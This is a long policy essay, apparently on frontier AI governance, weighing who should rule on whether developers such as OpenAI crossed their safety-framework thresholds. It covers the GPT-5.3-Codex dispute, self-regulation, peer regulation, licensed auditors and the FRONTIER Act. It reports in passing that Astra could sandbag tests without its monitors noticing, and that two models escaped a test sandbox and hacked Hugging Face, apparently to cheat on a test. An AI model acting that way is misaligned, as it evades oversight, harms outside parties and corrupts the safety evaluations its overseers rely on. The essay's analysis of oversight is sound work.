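# Who should rule on whether an AI developer crossed its own risk threshold

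## Risk thresholds and what there is to rule on

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities of its models it would treat as dangerous, and what it will do once a model has them. The frameworks cover the most capable general-purpose systems, often called frontier models, and large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks were voluntary promises at first, but since January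 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the ones they publish.

In most cases, the company that wrote the framework also decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the company has kept its promises. Several proposals would give these decisions to someone else. Judging these proposals requires knowing how the promises work and what there is to decide.

### How an if-then commitment works

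The core of a safety framework is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of ability (the risk threshold), the developer will apply stated safeguards before going any further. Reaching the threshold counts as a crossing.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests before a release, each with a score fixed beforehand that signals a possible crossing. They try to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by testing a version that almost never refuses, because a real attacker would look for ways around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for deeper study by experts. After a crossing, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence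 that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI sets two threshold levels: a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws of practical use to an attacker. Google DeepMind's framework has a comparable threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.0, which METR quoted in December 2025, a model reaches the first level when it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios",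 resulting in additional "expected harm at severe scale".

Neither threshold is numerical, so somebody has to decide what counts as reasonably hardened or as severe. In a separate post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described the High level differently, as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion seems like a lower bar than automating one. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which make thresholds easier to apply but dependent on the quality of the benchmark.

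OpenAI carried out every step of one of these commitments in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 7 that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it was sure. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine. It had also turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company judged these refusals and its other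 protections sufficient, and released the model on September 3.

OpenAI made every decision in that sequence, including some that an outsider might have questioned. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards to match. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident, held back one large training run until August 28, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could reply that it had the safeguards by the time it confirmed the crossing. One could still fairly ask whether a partial pause on a suspected crossing counts as a "halt", and the framework doesn't assign anyone outside the company to decide.

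Outsiders do get the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing, the results in each risk category and the reasons for the release, plus information on safeguards if the model is past the High threshold. The company may redact or summarise any of this to protect its intellectual property or for safety. Cards can be frank, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a digest of Astra's card, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without its monitors noticing. Cards also include findings from outside testers. But the developer selects and writes up the material, so anyone who wants to challenge a release starts from the developer's account of the evidence.

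### Three questions in one accusation

People who accuse a developer of breaking its safety promises usually treat three separate questions as one: whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the required safeguards were in place, and what should happen if they were not.

The offence is a breach, meaning a failure to do what the framework requires, rather than the crossing of a threshold. Astra crossed a threshold, but OpenAI says it then did what it had promised. A breach can also occur without a crossing, for example if a developer skips tests it had undertaken to run. Whether there was a crossing, whether there was a breach and what the consequence should be are also questions for different people. Finding a crossing takes people who can test models. Finding a breach takes someone who can establish what the developer did and interpret what its framework required. Choosing a consequence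 takes judgements about fault, deterrence and proportion, which test results cannot supply. All three questions came up in a dispute over an OpenAI coding model in February 2026.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold, and was treating it as High because it could not rule this out.

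The evidence came from three sets of tests. The first consisted of professional-level hacking puzzles. In the second, the model had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor. In the third, it had to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's 8. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's bar on all three. OpenAI regards that as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

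So it was uncertain whether the threshold had been crossed, and the argument was a technical one about how well the tests represented real attacks. OpenAI settled it with a precautionary rule. Since the company had accepted the High rating, its critics did not need to contest the point.

They contested the safeguards instead. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that its framework requires at this level. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, rather than being misused by a criminal. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply that the protections apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with"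 long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said the model did not have. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack.

The disputed passage is a row in a table where OpenAI lists each threshold's capability, associated risk and safeguards in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the risk column describes two dangers. The first is more cyberattacks. The second is that models able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. In the safeguards column, OpenAI calls for protections against misalignment, to the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment", and does not make them conditional on autonomy.

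| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the misalignment safeguards apply | Whenever a model is High for cybersecurity | Only when a High model also has long-range autonomy |
| Wording in its favour | The safeguards column, which has no autonomy condition | The risk column, which ties the danger to autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI owed the safeguards, so going without them was a breach | OpenAI owed no such safeguards, so there was no breach |

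In a note in the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A reasonable argument supports the company's reading. The heading of the last column describes its guidelines as "risk-specific", and OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards starts with the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment. If the danger arises only in an autonomous model, a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguard.

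The rest of the framework supports the opposite reading. OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. This suggests that the company must demonstrate low autonomy with evidence in a Safeguards Report, and cannot cite low autonomy as a reason to skip the report. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already calls for a misalignment report if a model with that capability is High in any category. If OpenAI is right, the line in the cyber row largely repeats that entry. Courts also often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies easily to a company that writes its own rules. On balance, the text favours the Midas Project, though a competent lawyer could defend either side,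 and model testing would not settle the matter.

The reading also determines which facts matter. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the question is whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards, and the company came close to conceding that it lacked them. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring did not block harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

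If OpenAI is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that is thin. The company acknowledged that it has no robust tests or thresholds for such autonomy and had relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. Some of the evidence in OpenAI's own card also seems to conflict with its conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI itself took the network simulations to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model failed to break three simulated networks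 and scored zero on Irregular's scenarios.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as having it. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with tests it considered robust, yet it treated the model as lacking it. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the proxies and the experts did point to a lack of autonomy. But the cyber decision triggered safeguards that OpenAI had already built, while the autonomy decision meant it did not need some safeguards it had not finished building. An adjudicator, meaning whoever gives the binding ruling, would have to say which default applies when the tests are inconclusive.

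Even if the adjudicator found a breach, the consequence would still be open. SB 53 allows penalties that could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem with the wording in the same document that announced the High rating, and it reported no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage or escape. The Midas Project answers that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a developer choose its own plan and change it as needed, and mainly requires the developer to follow the plan and be honest about it. Someone who fully accepts the Midas Project's reading could still think a corrected text was remedy enough, or could want a heavy fine because developers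 would otherwise learn to draft vaguely.

No public ruling on any of this seems to have followed. In February 2026 the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework for the purposes of California's law. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have to apply the Preparedness Framework as it stood on the day of release, which OpenAI has since publicly interpreted.

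### Who could rule

There are four main candidates for adjudicator. The developer could keep judging itself, through internal bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board. Private auditors licensed by the government, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), could do it. Regulators could investigate suspected breaches and courts could decide them, as they do in other industries. Or governments and developers could set up a separate tribunal, modelled on the one that hears doping cases in sport.

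Anti-doping is a useful comparison because it too judges powerful competitors on technical evidence that the accused often disputes and few onlookers can check. It also divides the work, with the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writing the code, anti-doping organizations testing athletes and bringing cases, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hearing final appeals in international cases.

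## The case for letting developers judge themselves

Most developers already decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and there are serious arguments for keeping it that way. The developer knows its model best, can decide within hours and does not have to show dangerous material to outsiders. It may also make stronger commitments if nobody can punish it for breaking them.

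### Knowledge, speed, secrecy and candour

Most of what an adjudicator would need to know is inside the company. Thomas (2026) accepts this in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, even while arguing against self-regulation by single companies. The details of training data, training techniques and safety tests are either proprietary or known only to insiders, and government rules on hiring and pay make it hard for an agency to recruit people who could interpret them. Testers also need time to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model can do, because techniques keep improving. Staff can keep trying for months after a visiting tester has to stop.

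A developer can also move fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) went online on August 7, after a few days of tests on Astra. The company wrote that it had concluded only "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some decisions have to be faster still. Under monitoring rules that OpenAI described later that month, staff who receive a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No tribunal could hold a hearing in that time. So the developer has to make the first decision, but someone else could still review it a month later, as courts do with emergency decisions by the police.

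The evidence for a crossing can be dangerous to share. In one set of tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it announced the Critical rating, so anyone who received the full test record that week would have had part of a working attack. Companies also want to keep their training methods secret from competitors.

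The argument from candour is that people set themselves harder goals when falling short carries no penalty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this idea through a published roadmap of safety goals, which are intended to be ambitious and are described as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company promises to grade its own progress openly. It had earlier pledged to stop training past a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. When it dropped that pledge in February 2026, a board member argued for more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

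OpenAI's documents offer some support for the argument. The company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it designated for California's law, to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that OpenAI says go beyond the law. This is roughly what one would expect if legal penalties made companies cautious about what they promise. However, an Anthropic executive explained the dropped pledge by pointing to competitors who were "blazing ahead", and did not mention fear of punishment. Evidently, a company may weaken a promise when rivals are moving faster, even if it faces no penalty for breaking it.

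Not all developers treat self-judgement as permanent. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, but did not ask it to change who judges developers. The requirement would extend the state's AI safety law, which OpenAI had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one industry executive suspected the extra costs would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway.

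### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI has published the most explicit decision process. Staff assemble the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, which the company itself then investigates.

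The board is the main check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These formal powers are substantial, but the directors depend on management for most of what they know about a model, and the framework doesn't require them to review a release beforehand.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group's advice would then become a binding internal ruling. Executives would still appoint the members who might have to overrule them, so the reform would probably also need a different method of appointment.

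At Anthropic, staff set out the evidence in Risk Reports, which cover a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. The reports also explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risk, and Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review them. Under the 2025 versions of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision together. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors.

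The 2026 policy gives the board and the trust a stronger role when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to dangers that other companies' models already pose. Both must then approve the decision, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance. A comparable OpenAI clause lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI must admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but its framework has no special requirement for board approval. Anthropic's rule is better designed, because executives in a race will find "everyone else is doing it" the easiest excuse to believe.

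Google DeepMind describes its process more loosely. Under the 2025 versions of its framework, when a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. The bodies the company named early that year, such as its AGI Safety Council, were internal, and the framework set out no procedure for Alphabet's board to overrule them.

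### The White House accord

The US government backed self-judgement on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed a one-page accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

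The accord has four voluntary steps. Each company will establish "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and create a board committee to review internal and external auditors' reports. The remaining step is presumably the internal audit. The companies also agreed to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

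The signatories said only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that he would name an official to oversee it, and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise".

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

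The accord would place an outside auditor in every signatory company, which is an improvement for those that had none. But the auditor checks whether controls work, which is a narrower job than ruling on a crossing or a breach. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own directors, and the four steps include no penalty for a company that ignores it. OpenAI went further in one respect in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot assessments by four outside research groups working on the company's premises. The groups evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, but they do not decide what it may release.

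### Letting developers judge each other

Thomas proposes a stricter form of self-regulation, in which developers would police one another under government supervision. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it, and the industry funds its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 member firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

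For AI, Congress would create a similar supervising agency and require every large developer to join a self-regulator. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum for this role, an industry association to which every major developer except xAI belongs. Each company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules.

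Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. The developer would have to submit results from further tests before releasing it, and if those results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. The agency would have the final say over such penalties, and could perhaps sue to suspend the model if the Forum did nothing.

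The plan keeps the inside knowledge and much of the speed. Small rule changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later. The plan also addresses the problem that undid Anthropic's pledge, which is that a company that delays a model for safety loses customers to those that don't. If membership is compulsory, every competitor has to meet the same standard. Developers can't easily agree on such a standard by themselves, because doing so risks breaking antitrust law.

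FINRA's history includes predictable failures. In 1994, Nasdaq dealers were revealed to have been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on governing boards. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud from inside the industry for years. Thomas argues that a fraudster could hide less easily among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of brokers, but concedes that such a small membership concentrates power. The proposed remedies are strong independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene.

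Having a dozen members also means that rivals would judge one another. In a case against OpenAI, the best-informed people on the board would work for Anthropic, Google and Meta. They might rule too harshly to delay a rival's product, or too leniently because their own models would be judged next. Sharing evidence with them would also be riskier than sharing it with a regulator, because a competitor could use what it learned about training methods. The independent directors and the agency would therefore have to do most of the judging in contested cases, which would make the scheme much more like regulation than self-judgement.

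### What OpenAI did when it judged itself

The best evidence for trusting developers is that OpenAI rated Astra Critical on its own initiative in the second half of 2026, when no outsider had the authority to make it do so. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute later supported the rating. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the resulting security rules, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

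OpenAI also stopped work more than once. The two-week pause in the summer affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. The company paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause covered both training and testing of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 28 the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported that day. Sam Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "sometimes" means not training a model at all.

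These were real sacrifices, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most persuasive. Astra reached customers less than four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. A high danger rating also advertises how capable a product is, and Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating on X when that model came out. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and got no such publicity in return. But it had other reasons to look careful that week, because its president was due at the White House the next day and its models' hacking was in the news.

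OpenAI's internal judges had also missed risks that the hacking exposed. In July 2026 two of its models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI later said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. According to Basu's summary, The New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If so, the people who best understood the danger worked inside the company, as the argument from knowledge predicts, but the decision-makers did not listen to them.

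The first pause followed that incident, and the second followed another containment failure. Both show that OpenAI will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it will stop because a test score has crossed a threshold.

### How the frameworks score

A developer can judge itself well only if its framework sets a definite standard to judge against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. It takes the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives each a weight. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and reasons, so that others can check it.

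Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Companies could therefore triple the median by copying whichever of them did best on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
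| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Both are ordinary in banks, and an AI company could adopt them without any advance in AI research.

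Stelling and colleagues also found that companies leave themselves wide discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers conclude that the frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

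The totals call for some caution because SaferAI staff helped write the risk management scheme behind the criteria, and young companies in a new field were bound to score badly against the nuclear industry. The study also measures what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and several frameworks have changed since. But the finding on discretion does not depend on the scoring scheme, and a company that has promised to pause "as appropriate" can hardly ever break that promise.

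### The cases nobody announces

OpenAI's record includes only the crossings it announced. If a developer decides that an ambiguous result falls short of a threshold, or never runs the test that would have revealed a crossing, the public doesn't find out. A company that declared three crossings would have the same public record whether its models crossed only those three thresholds or crossed ten and it missed or denied the other seven. GPT-5.3-Codex may be a denied crossing, since OpenAI decided without a robust test that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Self-declared cases can therefore show that a developer is sometimes willing to rule against its own commercial interest, but not how often it does so when it should. To measure that, somebody else would have to test a sample of the models that the developer cleared.

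The record on breaches is even thinner. When OpenAI published the current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Its examples of adequate safeguards covered only the High level. In August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company announced a rewrite of the framework. It released the model on September 3, apparently before finishing that rewrite. It had worked out what the Critical level required in the same weeks that it judged whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. At the end of September, it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wanted before frontier training continued, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

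This may not have been a breach, because an expectation is not a promise. An independent adjudicator would at least have had to consider the question, and OpenAI did not mention the issue when it announced the rating or the release. Developers do sometimes admit to lapses. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed several, including a set of tests that it had finished a few days late, and judged that they had posed little risk. Those lapses were easy to admit. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the alleged breach was serious and depended on the meaning of a sentence, OpenAI called the sentence ambiguous and adopted the reading that cleared the company.

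## The case for licensed private auditors

An outsider could find threshold crossings that a developer misses or denies, but only with access to the developer's models and records. Supporters of licensed private auditing want to give experts that access without making them civil servants. Under their scheme, the government sets a safety standard and licenses private bodies to check whether developers meet it, and competition among those bodies keeps their methods current.

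### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, calls this arrangement a regulatory market. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government requires companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice, and focuses on supervising those regulators. It sets an outcome, such as a ceiling on some risk, and licenses regulators whose methods seem capable of achieving it. The regulators write the detailed rules, run the tests and inspect their clients. If a regulator's clients keep missing the target, the government withdraws that regulator's licence.

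Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, has proposed a voluntary version that he calls private governance. Developers who chose to have a private body certify them would get protection from some lawsuits over harm involving their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs to legislators, presents them as an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and industry self-policing. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no corporate donations, including from AI developers.

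The fullest argument for private auditors is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Ball is one of its 48 authors, though not all of them endorse every claim. The paper argues that publishing more information cannot create enough trust by itself, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries. Relying on the government alone would require it to have enough skilled people and move quickly enough. Private auditors could see the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

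Using private auditors answers part of the secrecy argument for self-judgement. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A developer that has found an unpatched browser flaw could show it to an auditor on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Private firms can also pay salaries that a government agency can't, which addresses Thomas's worry about recruitment.

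Competition between auditors is also supposed to help oversight keep up with models, which change faster than laws. A test written into law in January may be useless by June, whereas a private auditor that invents a better one can use it straight away. But auditors compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer an easy auditor to a good one. In Hadfield's scheme, a lenient auditor risks losing its licence. That works well where failures are frequent. If toasters approved by one certifier keep catching fire, the government soon notices. AI catastrophes should be very rare, so a few years without one would be little evidence of which auditors had been careful. The government would have to judge the auditors' methods directly, which would require some of the expertise that private auditors were meant to supply.

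### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed attempt to write this model into American law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. They developed it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. An earlier discussion draft of that framework would have required large developers to hire federally licensed IVOs for their audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

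Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence, and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an IVO, which has a broader role.

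A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, staff qualifications, procedure for prescribing corrections and way of keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods.

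An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to report problems, and probably doubtful ones too. Lawsuits are less of a threat to them, because the bill gives them immunity from suits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

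An IVO may interview staff and inspect unredacted documents, records and systems. The developer can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO must disclose any material limit on what it saw. Its assessment covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, that would have included the internal deployment at the centre of the complaint.

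The IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it judges that the risks require it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. If the IVO learns something that invalidates one of its earlier findings, it must report the change within seven days. These provisions matter because the whole Astra episode, from OpenAI's first suspicion to the release, could have fallen between two routine reports. The bill does not make a developer wait for its IVO's opinion before releasing a model.

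### What an IVO decides

An IVO mainly judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

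The IVO also determines whether the developer followed its own framework, and it can criticise the framework itself. This gives it an advantage over a plain compliance audit, because it could report that a vague promise is inadequate even if the company has kept it.

However, the bill does not require the IVO to rule on each crossing. A model could have or lack acceptable safeguards whether or not it had reached a threshold. Technical auditors are also an odd choice for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. Testers can help estimate both effects, but how much added risk the faster research would justify is a political question.

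In a regulatory market, the government is supposed to answer that question before the private bodies start work. The bill supplies only a general formula, and each IVO proposes its own way of applying it. The Under Secretary approves each plan and sets minimum requirements for all assessments. Unless those requirements are strict, two licensed IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

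### After an adverse finding

The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold it back or soften it first. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

If the report recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must send this opinion and the report's key findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

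If the IVO still considers the response inadequate, the routine procedure has no further step. A developer can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting the facts in its report to the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no express penalty for failing to make the recommended corrections. It does instruct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap.

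An IVO that finds a present or impending catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

Fathom supports the bill but wants to keep refining it with the sponsors. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" in the press release and said more action would be needed. The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

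### Illinois, Connecticut and California

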